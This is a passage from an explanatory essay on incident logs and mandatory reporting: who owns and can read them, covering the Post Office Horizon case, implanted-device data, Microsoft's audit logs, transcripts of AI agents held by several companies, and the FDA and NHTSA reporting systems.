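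Patients' advocates object that confidentiality hides facts from the people who were harmed. Some told HHS OIG that hospitals may be sending reports to a patient safety organisation solely to keep them from patients and families, which would be a misuse of the Act. OIG did not establish whether this happens. The medical record stays available, but a family may struggle to understand it without the hospital's analysis.

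The objection also matters for the incentive to read, because a privilege that makes incidents harder for outsiders to discover lowers s as well as L. The operator then has less reason to fear being caught not looking. A safer privilege would protect the opinions in an analysis but guarantee victims the underlying log and a factual account of what happened. Raising the penalty for not investigating, as Pfaff and Sanchirico propose, would not hide anything from victims.

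### Avoidance or lack of capacity?

Hospitals miss many harmful events without any obvious plan to overlook them. The inspector general asked hospitals about 266 events that had harmed Medicare patients. Advisory Board (2025) reports that hospitals had not captured 49% of them in any reporting or surveillance system, and that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, said another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and admitted that 8% should have been captured, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

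HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. Hospitals may keep these definitions out of habit or because they are convenient, though staff would be unlikely to admit to an inspector that convenience was the reason. Hospitals also did little with the events they captured. Of 48 with enough information, they investigated 17 and made changes after 11, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Either lack of time or reluctance could explain these figures.

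Better evidence would come from watching what operators do when their costs change. If a hospital gets free software that reads its pump logs and starts using it, the obstacle was probably the cost of reading them (c). If it leaves the software switched off until its lawyers confirm that the results are privileged, the obstacle was liability (L). Comparing the logs that an operator reads with those it doesn't would also help. A company short of staff should neglect logs about billing and theft as well as those about injuries, whereas one avoiding liability would read the billing and theft logs carefully and leave the injury logs unread.

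An operator's response to a first bad finding is also evidence of whether it wanted to know more. Anthropic greatly widened its search, gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. This response is hard to reconcile with a wish not to know, whatever the reason for the earlier lack of review. Philips Respironics, by contrast, limited its 2018 inquiry to one family of ventilators. Internal documents could settle such cases, especially if they show that a request for staff was refused or that a lawyer advised against putting something in writing.

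When the problem is that nobody was responsible, the evidence looks different. Several teams each knew something, but none had the job of putting it together, as with OpenAI's message board. Appointing someone to do that would help OpenAI, but would do little at a company whose managers prefer not to know what that person would find.

Understaffing can be a form of avoidance. A company that never pays anyone to read its injury logs doesn't have to decide to ignore any particular log, and its managers can truthfully say they didn't know. Investigators would need to ask who set the budget and what that person had reason to suspect at the time.

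## Who owns the log, and who can open it?

People harmed by an operator may want to open a log that the operator has reasons to leave closed. Whether they can depends on who legally owns the log, who has custody of it (holds a copy), who has the software and knowledge to decode it, and who has a legal right to demand it. These are often different people, and someone can own a log without being able to read it.

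### What a driver owns

American law is unusually clear about who owns a car's log. The *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the lessee. According to EPIC's *Senate Committee Approves Modest Driver Privacy Bill* (2015), anyone else needs the owner's consent or a court or administrative order, unless the data is for a federal safety investigation, emergency medical care after a crash, or traffic-safety research. Investigators and researchers must remove personal information.

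Hirst Applegate, a Wyoming law firm, points out that consent can come from "an owner", even one who didn't own the car at the time of the crash. An insurer that takes ownership of a wrecked car could presumably consent to its own download of the data.

Owners can also hire someone with a retrieval tool to read the data. But the Act covers only event data recorders, so it would not have given the Tesla driver in Key Largo any claim to the snapshot on the company's server.

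### Hugo Campos's defibrillator

Hugo Campos, a Californian with abnormally thick heart muscle, has had a Medtronic defibrillator in his chest since November 2007, according to MedCity News' *Patient's demand for his device data leads Medtronic to uncharted territory*. He had frequent attacks of abnormal heart rhythm that were not life-threatening but caused dizziness, fainting and chest pain. In MIT Technology Review's *Getting Health Data from Inside Your Body* (2011), he says he wanted the device's data to help him work out what triggered the attacks.

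Campos began asking Medtronic for the raw data in 2008. David Steinhaus, a medical director at the company, told NPR in a story carried by KBIA (2012) that Medtronic had no objection in principle, but that the data was highly technical and patients might misinterpret it. That worry is reasonable, although a patient could take the data to a specialist. Campos thought manufacturers' motives were mostly commercial. IEEE Spectrum's *Should You Have Unfettered Access to Your Implanted Medical Device Data* reports that manufacturers were exploring ways to sell such data to health systems and insurers, so both explanations may be true.

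Campos could not decode the log from the recorder implanted in his body, and he had no right to demand a readable copy. US health-privacy law lets patients see the records their healthcare provider holds, but it did not treat raw data held by a device manufacturer as part of those records.

MobiHealthNews' *Twitter helps data liberation advocate Campos to a small victory* describes how Campos eventually got some of the data after another patient advocate, Dave deBronkart, embarrassed Medtronic's chief executive on Twitter. The executive had posted about enjoying the data from his own fitness device, and deBronkart pointed out that he was not letting Campos see his. Most patients can't count on getting their data this way.

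Campos also joined a campaign to change US copyright law, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The ban could cover the lock on a device's data, so a patient who decoded the data from his own heart implant risked breaking the law. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions, allowed patients to get past the locks on their implants' data. A 2021 revision extended the exemption to devices outside the body and to people acting on a patient's behalf. The exemption removes a legal threat, but manufacturers do not have to supply a key or explain the format.

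### How the access laws compare

European law starts from the right to demand data and has less to say about who owns it.

| Law | Who can use it | What it gives them | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Driver Privacy Act | A vehicle's owner or lessee | Ownership of the event data recorder's data and, mostly, control over who retrieves it | Data on the manufacturer's servers |
| US copyright exemption | Patients and people acting for them | Permission to get past the lock on a device's data | Any duty on the manufacturer to help |
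| EU Data Act | Users of connected products, including people who rent them | The product's data, free and in a machine-readable format, with what they need to interpret it | The manufacturer's own conclusions from the data, and some trade secrets |
| EU data-protection law | Anyone the data is about | A copy of their personal data, normally within a month | Data that does not relate to an identifiable person |

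The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closest to what Campos wanted. A manufacturer can require confidentiality before handing over trade secrets. It can refuse outright only in exceptional cases, where it can show that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage.

Data-protection law also covers people who never bought or used the product. A pedestrian could ask a carmaker for footage in which she is identifiable, but she would have to know that the footage existed and who held it, and ask before the company deleted it.

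### The Post Office and Horizon

When the British Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls at its branches, it could get at the log and they couldn't. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied from 1999, recorded each branch's sales and cash. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed manager who ran the branch. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014.

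Fujitsu's contract required it to keep an audit trail of all transactions and events, protected against alteration and deletion. The Post Office had to send Fujitsu an audit record query to see this data. Contract papers attached to an email from Simpson (2008), in *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)*, set out the terms. In 2003 Fujitsu had to answer at most 330 queries a year under the basic limit, each covering one branch for up to 31 days. For at most 150 of them, it also had to check the helpdesk records and equipment fault logs to see whether the data was sound, which might have shown that Horizon was at fault.

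In September 2004 the Post Office raised its total limit to 720 queries, which cost about £160,000 more a year. If the limit had been 330 until then, each additional query cost about £410. A Fujitsu witness told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) that the allowance for litigation was 250.

The Post Office had well over 10,000 branches, so 720 queries a year could cover less than 1% of branch-months. The Post Office seems to have used most of them. Patterson (2023), in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, cites a request from early November 2005 numbered 421 to 423. If Fujitsu numbered queries in order from April, when the contract year began, the Post Office was making about 700 a year.

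The terms had changed little by 2024. The Post Office could look up the latest 12 months of data itself, but for older data it still had an allowance of 720 queries a year, according to its lawyers' letter, Burges Salmon's *Process of Making ARQ Request to Fujitsu* (2024). Each further query cost £225, and answers typically took two to six weeks. Fujitsu later refunded the extra charges for July 2020 to December 2023 and agreed not to charge for further queries made for one of the compensation schemes.

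These prices might discourage routine checks, but they are trivial beside the cost of a prosecution.

### What the courts found

In a 2019 judgment, now on the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website, the High Court examined how the Post Office had used the data. Experts for both sides agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It relied instead on management data from other systems, including Credence, which did not always record what the subpostmaster had typed.

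The Post Office's barrister argued that it was unrealistic to expect anyone to "crack open" a sealed store of audit data hundreds of times a day. The judge, Peter Fraser, accepted that routine corrections did not require it. But he could think of no sensible reason for not reading the data when a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall, especially in a criminal case.

An incident at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows the difference that access to the audit data could make. Credence data appeared to show that the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone-bill payment, and the Post Office made him pay the money back. He denied doing so and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and Fraser noted that the error would not have come to light if this subpostmaster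 hadn't.

The Post Office's reluctance to look went beyond the audit data. In 2013 a subpostmaster reported that Horizon had created a phantom cheque, and a senior Post Office official replied by email that "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things". Fraser described the attitude as complacency "bordering on fearfulness" of what an investigation might find. In the earlier model, the Post Office's L was large, because one confirmed fault could have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions.

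Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions it considered. The Post Office conceded that its failures of investigation and disclosure had denied all 39 people a fair trial. The court went further and held that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to the public conscience.

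### Would the audit data have been enough?

Even subpostmasters who obtained the audit data might not have been able to defend themselves with it. The standard extract contained about ten fields, such as the time, product and sales value, while the full store also held keystrokes. Patterson, a Fujitsu director, told the inquiry the company could not confirm that the extracts alone would have shown a subpostmaster whether Horizon was working correctly.

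The store was also incomplete. In 2001 Fujitsu discovered that backup tapes at two data centres had both failed for the same six days of August 2000. A courier then lost one of the tapes while taking it to be examined. Fujitsu recovered all but about one day of the data from other archives.

More seriously, Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and these would look like the subpostmaster's own. The company that held the evidence might therefore also have caused the shortfall. An independent expert would have needed access to Fujitsu's support records as well as the branch's transactions.

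Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch, lost a civil case that the Post Office brought against him. In 2005 Fujitsu sent the Post Office a CD of extracts covering the first three months of 2004, but Fujitsu's records do not show how much of it the Post Office gave Castleton. When the inquiry later asked for the original data for a day in February 2004, the data no longer existed, and the only surviving disc Fujitsu could find began in March. Fujitsu kept data for 18 months at first and for seven years from 2004, and stopped deleting it only in 2014.

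The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that the organisation's leaders should have realised that the system had faults, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. That volume deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. The inquiry's chair was still working on the rest a year later, when he published *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026). According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the police are waiting for it before they recommend any criminal charges.

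### Logs for premium customers

In 2023 some Microsoft customers could not see a crucial log because they had bought the cheaper subscription. A hacking group that Microsoft linked to China began breaking into email accounts that May. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the US State Department discovered the break-ins about a month later and alerted Microsoft.

The department had a log of each time a person or program opened a mail item. Because it knew which programs normally did so, it could spot one that didn't belong. In *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the FBI wrote that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. Microsoft normally provided this log only to premium customers, so a customer on the standard subscription could have had the same intruder without being able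 to find out.

Microsoft was charging customers extra for the logs that exposed its own mistake. It later acknowledged that an error in its code had let the attackers forge their credentials. Charging for logs has some justification, since storing them costs money and many customers never look at them.

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give standard customers more of these logs. The change reached all US federal agencies in February 2024. According to CISA, Microsoft also began turning the logs on automatically that month and keeping them for 180 days by default instead of 90. Premium customers get a year, according to Redmondmag's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023). CISA had apparently been asking for better logging for more than a year before the announcement, so the publicity about the intrusion probably helped persuade Microsoft.

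More access to the logs did not guarantee that people would read them more. In January, CISA (2025) published a step-by-step guide to using the new logs, which record the mail people open and send and the searches they make. The State Department had caught the intruder because it already knew what normal activity looked like.

### An AI agent's log has several owners

An AI agent's record can be harder to assemble than any of these, because several organisations may each hold part of it. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI agent to return one item, and the agent cancels three orders and refunds the wrong card. The shop built the agent on another company's model and connected it to a payment firm, so the record may be split among the three companies.

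| Holder | What it probably has | What it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text going into and out of the model, including its full written reasoning, for a limited time | The customer's order history and what finally happened to the money |
| Shop | Its instructions to the agent, the customer's account, and whichever tool calls it chose to save | The full written reasoning |
| Payment firm | The refund requests and when they arrived | The conversation, and perhaps any sign that an AI agent sent the requests |
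| Customer | The chat on the screen and any emails | Nearly everything else |

The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2025 gave customers like the shop ownership of the model's output. But according to both companies' developer documentation, many reasoning models returned only a summary of their written reasoning. The full version could come back encrypted, so the customer could store it and send it back to the model but not read it. Customers also paid for the hidden reasoning as output. The shop could therefore hold, and arguably own, the most revealing part of the log without being able to read it.

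The developer can read the reasoning but may not keep it for long. In 2025, Anthropic kept exchanges for 30 days by default, and OpenAI generally kept the logs it used to detect abuse for up to 30 days. Both let approved customers arrange for no storage. Anthropic kept exchanges for up to two years if it had flagged them as breaking its usage policy, so records of ordinary mistakes that its systems were not looking for were deleted soonest. A shopper who notices the wrong refund on a statement six weeks later may find that only the shop's copy survives, if the shop made one.

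Combining the records also takes technical work. Fraser's judgment mentions that Credence's timestamps differed from Fujitsu's by an hour, which made disputes harder to investigate even with only two sets of records. With four, investigators need a shared identifier that follows each request from the chat to the payment. The shop is best placed to add one because it connects the other parties, and its contracts could require them to keep matching records for, say, a year.

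People outside these contracts have the weakest position. If the agent had broken into a stranger's website, the site's owner would have their own server logs but no contract with anyone who held the transcript. Data-protection law would help only with personal data. The EU Data Act mainly covers physical products and the services that come with them, so it would often not apply to an agent running on a server. The owner could still file a lawsuit, which requires knowing whom to sue, or ask the developer to share the transcript voluntarily.

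### Privacy and trade secrets

There are good reasons not to open transcripts to everyone with a grievance. They can contain medical questions, passwords and a company's unreleased plans, often belonging to people who had nothing to do with the incident. Developers also worry that competitors could use a model's full reasoning to train their own models. Keeping transcripts for longer increases these risks, because it leaves more data for a thief or a court to obtain.

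OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Those details are hard to remove when people describe their own lives in the text, so the court also relied on confidentiality rules that limit who can see the sample.

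Sealed storage is one compromise. The developer would encrypt each transcript and keep it for a year or two, but split the key with an outside body so that neither could open the file alone. They would agree beforehand on what justifies opening it, such as a court order or a credible report of harm. The developer could also deposit a checksum of each file, which would reveal any later alteration without disclosing the contents. Users would still lose some privacy, since they would have to accept that a deleted conversation might survive.

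Supervised access protects trade secrets better. An independent expert reads the log on the holder's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and reports only the findings that bear on the dispute. Courts already handle secret source code in much the same way, and METR's work inside OpenAI was a voluntary version. Supervised access costs more than mailing a disc, and it depends on the expert being free to choose what to search for.

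The trade-secret objection is also much weaker for one transcript than for millions. A competitor would learn little from a single run in which an agent refunded the wrong card, but the customer or the shop might need only that run. Privacy is easier to protect too, because an expert can check a few pages by hand for other people's details.

Whoever designs such a system should be clear about what "sealed" means. Fraser accepted that Horizon's audit store was sealed in the sense that nobody should be able to change its data. The Post Office had treated the seal as a reason not to read the data.

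## Do mandatory reports to regulators get read?

A regulator can order every company in an industry to report its failures, which gives it access that injured people usually lack. US regulators have done this for medical devices and for cars that wholly or partly drive themselves. They mostly receive incident reports written by the companies, rather than logs. Officials, researchers and journalists do read some of these reports closely, often because something else has already made them suspicious. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, receives too many reports to read them all closely.

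### The device rule

The FDA published its main reporting rule for medical devices, 21 CFR Part 803, in 1995. The rule sets separate reporting duties for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals.

| Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Deadline after learning of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
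| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

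eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the current text of the manufacturer's duty, starts the 30 days when the company learns something, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. The company does not need to be sure that its device was at fault. It must also investigate each event and evaluate the cause, so the rule does demand analysis, but from the company that may have the most to lose from it.

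The malfunction category covers some near misses, which few reporting rules do. If a pump runs at ten times the set rate while a nurse is testing it, nobody is hurt, but the manufacturer must report the fault once it learns of it. LegalFix's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*, a copy of the rule's section on hospitals, lists only deaths and serious injuries as events that hospitals must report individually. The manufacturer therefore depends on the nurse or an engineer choosing to tell it about the fault.

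Suppose instead that the pump seriously injures a patient. The hospital has ten working days to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to send the FDA an electronic report with a description of the event and codes for the type of problem. Even if both meet their deadlines, the FDA may not hear for six weeks. The report goes into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, and the FDA publishes a version without the patient's identity. The manufacturer does not have to attach the pump's log. Manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, so the FDA mostly sees their version of events (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

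### Over two million reports a year

MAUDE received 14.4 million reports from 2020 to 2025, about 2.4 million a year (Chen, 2026, *FDA MAUDE Trends 2020–2025*). More than half concerned diabetes devices, such as glucose monitors.

The most common device reports describe familiar problems, much like the falls that fill hospital reporting systems. In openFDA, the FDA's public data service, the most common problem code on reports from April to August 2026 means that an implant, typically a dental one, did not fuse with the bone. That code was used about 173,000 times, and another 157,000 uses were for incorrect or imprecise readings. A report of a new and dangerous fault arrives among these.

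The number of people who read these reports is much harder to find. In March 2026, the FDA said its seven databases cost $37 million a year to run and took in about 6 million reports a year, on everything from vaccines to pet food, but the announcement did not include the number of staff who review them. In 2009, the US health department's inspector general found that the FDA's device centre did not consistently read new device reports promptly and rarely acted when companies sent them late. That finding is old, but the FDA now receives far more device reports than it did then.

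As a rough estimate, reading 2.4 million reports a year at ten minutes each would take 400,000 hours, or about 235 full-time readers. At $60 an hour, that would cost $24 million. The FDA expects its new database to save about $120 million over five years, which is also $24 million a year, so a quick human reading of every device report is affordable in principle. Following up on the reports would cost much more, because somebody would have to call the hospital, obtain the device and press the manufacturer for its data.

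The FDA has recently lost some of the people best able to judge whether an AI device has failed. In Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, current and former staff describe a unit of about 40 AI scientists that lost around 15 to layoffs and departures in early 2025. A second unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its 30 staff. These people mainly assessed products and advised colleagues rather than reading incoming reports, but the staff who do read them need such experts to consult when they suspect that an algorithm has failed.

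### Reports that arrive late

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which manufacturers learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They used about 4.4 million first reports from September 2019 to December 2022. MedTech Dive gives the results:

| When the report arrived | Share of reports |
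|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were late, and two thirds of those were more than five months overdue. The true number could be higher, because some of the undated reports may also have been late. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so enforcement looks practical, since the FDA could remove much of the delay by dealing with a few companies.

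Late reports can also result from a company reviewing its old records. Becton Dickinson, which makes the Alaris pump, said that its late reports came from a retrospective review of 2 million service records after an inspection, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). If so, reviewing the records made the company look worse in the study than ignoring them would have. Regulators could avoid discouraging such reviews by lowering penalties for companies that disclose their own old violations, as the Environmental Protection Agency does, though Becton Dickinson began this one only after an inspection.

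### Summaries that hid the details

For decades the FDA let some manufacturers send a quarterly spreadsheet, which the public could not see, instead of individual reports. Companies used this programme, called alternative summary reporting, to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*.

The FDA said that the programme let it review events more efficiently, which is plausible, because a reviewer will learn more from one table than from a thousand forms describing the same well-understood problem. But the programme could mislead people outside the agency. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for a device's failures could find very few and conclude that it was safe. The FDA closed the programme in 2019 and released millions of reports dating back to 1999, as Medtech Insight's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse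 Events* describes. A public replacement lets makers of eligible devices send quarterly summaries of some malfunctions.

*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study published that November in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, which found that the FDA had continued the older practice of summary reporting in part, through exemptions it never made public. Of the summary reports, 57% were coded as having no identified problem with the device or its use, and 38% as having insufficient information. Eleven percent of them wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. To get the details missing from the summaries, the FDA would have to go back to the manufacturer.

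### Can the form describe an AI's mistake?

The form has codes for ordinary software problems, and manufacturers use them. The openFDA counts for April to August 2026 include 11,850 uses of "Computer Software Problem" and 4,503 of "Application Program Problem". But they also include 15,295 uses of the code meaning that no appropriate term was available. The counts cover all kinds of device, so they don't show how often the missing term concerned software.

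An AI system that runs exactly as designed but is wrong too often is harder to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that tells a patient he has an 80% chance of a disease. If he turns out to be healthy, the program was not necessarily wrong, because it also gave him a 20% chance of being healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, even though no single patient's case proves it. Part 803 collects events one at a time, so this failure might never produce a report.

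A similar gap exists when a program becomes less accurate because new patients differ from those in its training data. Doctors may stop using a tool that gives poor advice, and Babic and colleagues point out that neither the doctors nor the manufacturer would normally report this. The researchers propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to a product's training data and the conditions of its use. A hospital's log of the program's predictions, matched with what later happened to the patients, could reveal both problems.

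The reports that do exist contain little about AI. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the reports, led by a machine that identifies microbes and a glucose monitor. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their manufacturers may just report more diligently.

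The AI reports were also less complete than those on devices in general. The event date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% overall, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43%. A reader who relied on the report categories would also have misunderstood three cases. Only two of the 943 reports were categorised as deaths, and in both the family had said or suggested that the glucose monitor was not involved. In a third report, categorised as an injury, software for analysing heart scans had apparently missed a patient's disease, but the company's investigation blamed a human analyst.

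Reading the descriptions helps, up to a point. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices and found that 25.2% were potentially related to AI, while another 34.5% contained too little information to tell. An earlier analysis of 266 events, described in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, traced 82% to problems with acquiring the data the AI needed. Only 11% involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithm. So a good description may usefully point an investigator to a badly taken scan rather than to the software.

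Most AI medical devices have no reports in the FDA's MAUDE database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found reports on 52 of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, just under 6%. The search also covered safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source.

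The lack of reports could be good news in some cases, because a company that tests its own product can recall it before anyone needs to file one. The researchers also searched by product and company name, which may have missed some reports. Still, an official who waited for reports before investigating would have had none to act on for about half of the recalled devices.

### Crashes involving automated driving

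Car companies report under a separate rule, the Standing General Order, which NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, issued in June 2021. Before 2021, NHTSA had few sources of timely crash notices, and what it learned varied between manufacturers, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). The order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window covers crashes in which the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, just before the collision.

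The order sets different reporting thresholds for two kinds of system. For Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the manufacturer must report a crash only if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The Key Largo crash would have qualified, but it happened two years before the order. For automated driving, where the system does all the driving, the company must also report much less serious crashes.

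NHTSA loosened the order with an amendment effective June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one day for a first report and ten for an update. Minor crashes of automated cars go into a monthly report. Companies no longer have to report a crash with no injury and less than $1,000 of property damage (Automotive Service Association, *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2025). They also no longer have to report a Level 2 car's crash just because the car needed towing.

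Some of this is sensible, since a company can rarely explain a crash within a day and there is usually little to learn from a scraped bumper. But the new threshold excludes some near misses. A car that fails to detect a post and gently bumps it could later fail to detect a person.

In autumn 2025, the order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In June 2026, NHTSA still had a page explaining the amended order and its data.

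NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. Tesla has often asked for this. NHTSA's staff can still read the full report, but an outside researcher may learn only that a Tesla hit something on a certain road in a certain month.

### What the crash reports led to

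In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with the company's Full Self-Driving system. Its staff had connected four crashes, reported under the order, that happened while the system was on and sun glare, fog or dust made it hard to see. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The four reports were enough to justify asking Tesla for more data, but not to prove a defect.

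Officials have also noticed late reports. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had sent many of its reports months after the crashes. The company attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

A prompt report can be just as misleading. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports under the order left out the dragging, even though it had video. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision, and NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.

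With the dragging left out, the crash looked like one that a human driver had caused and the Cruise car could hardly have avoided. The mistake Cruise most needed to fix came after the first impact, and only someone who had seen the video or the car's log would have known about it.

### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose, using invented figures, that fleet A reports 40 crashes in a year and fleet B reports 6. If fleet A's cars drove 20 million miles and fleet B's drove 2 million, fleet A had 2 reported crashes per million miles and fleet B had 3. Unless the owners disclose those mileages, fleet A looks far more dangerous.

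That comparison still assumes that both fleets report all their crashes. If fleet A's cars detect only half of theirs, it actually had 80 crashes, or 4 per million miles, which makes it the more dangerous fleet. The type of driving also matters, because a car is more likely to hit a pedestrian in a mile of crowded city streets than in a mile of motorway.

The Standing General Order collects crash reports but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Some companies publish their mileage, but they choose what to publish. Companies probably also differ a great deal in how well they detect crashes. A manufacturer whose cars constantly send it data may learn of a crash within minutes, while one without such data may learn of it only from a customer's complaint. A company with better logs could therefore appear to have less safe cars because it reports more of its crashes. NHTSA also warns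 that several companies may report the same crash and disagree about the details, so the number of reports may exceed the number of crashes.

Device researchers have the same difficulty. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examines reports on MAGEC rods, which surgeons implant in children with curved spines and later lengthen with a magnet. The researchers found 1,016 adverse events, but the manufacturer had not disclosed how many children had the rods. A published figure put the number at 3,000 by May 2019, and the researchers guessed that another 3,000 had received them since, which gave about one report for every six children. The ratio would be about one in four if only 1,000 more children had received the rods, and about one in twelve if 9,000 had. Most of the children had two rods, so the ratio per rod would be about half as high.

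Researchers can sometimes get better figures from manufacturers. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that protects the rectum during prostate radiotherapy, used yearly US sales figures from the manufacturer. Sales are an imperfect measure of use, but comparing them with the number of reports at least shows whether reports are rising faster than the number of patients. A regulator could require every manufacturer to provide sales figures.

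Even a large increase in reports is hard to interpret without knowing how often a device is used. Reuters counted eight reports on the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons' instruments during sinus operations, in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021. Over the next four years or so there were at least 100, and at least 10 people were injured. The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, but the rate per use would not have changed if surgeons also used the system nine times as often. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the AI caused an injury.

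Both explanations remain possible. The missing figures are a reason to get TruDi's usage data and the logs from those operations rather than dismiss the reports. A few reports can justify an investigation when they describe the same unusual failure in detail, as the reports of the four Tesla crashes did. Rates are essential for showing that one product is safer than another, or that a product has got worse.

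### Filing or analysis?

Critics of mandatory reporting can argue that it mainly produces paperwork. Companies meet their legal duty by sending a form, which officials store and may never compare with similar ones. The cases of GM's ignition switch and Philips Respironics' foam support this view, since regulators held relevant reports years before the recalls.

Surgical staplers provide evidence both that mandatory reports get read and that they don't. Surgeons use staplers to cut and close tissue inside the body, and a misfire can cause fatal bleeding. In March 2019 the FDA announced that it had received more than 41,000 reports on staplers and their staples since 2011, including 366 deaths. A later count that included summary reports previously unavailable to the public came to nearly 110,000. In 2021 the agency moved staplers for internal use into a stricter class, which requires manufacturers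 to show the FDA evidence before selling a new one.

The stapler reports helped establish that the hazard was real and widespread, which no single hospital could have done. But they had been accumulating for years before the FDA acted, around the time that journalists were asking about them. The database worked well as evidence once people were asking about staplers, but it was much less effective at prompting them to ask.

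If that is typical, letting more people ask questions helps. The Capitol Forum, a news service for investors and lawyers, goes through the device reports every month. Its *Maude Monthly* (2026) reported that a backlog of reports from Abbott indicated the company had known of problems with its FreeStyle Libre glucose monitors for years. A late report can therefore still be useful if it includes the date the company learned of the event.

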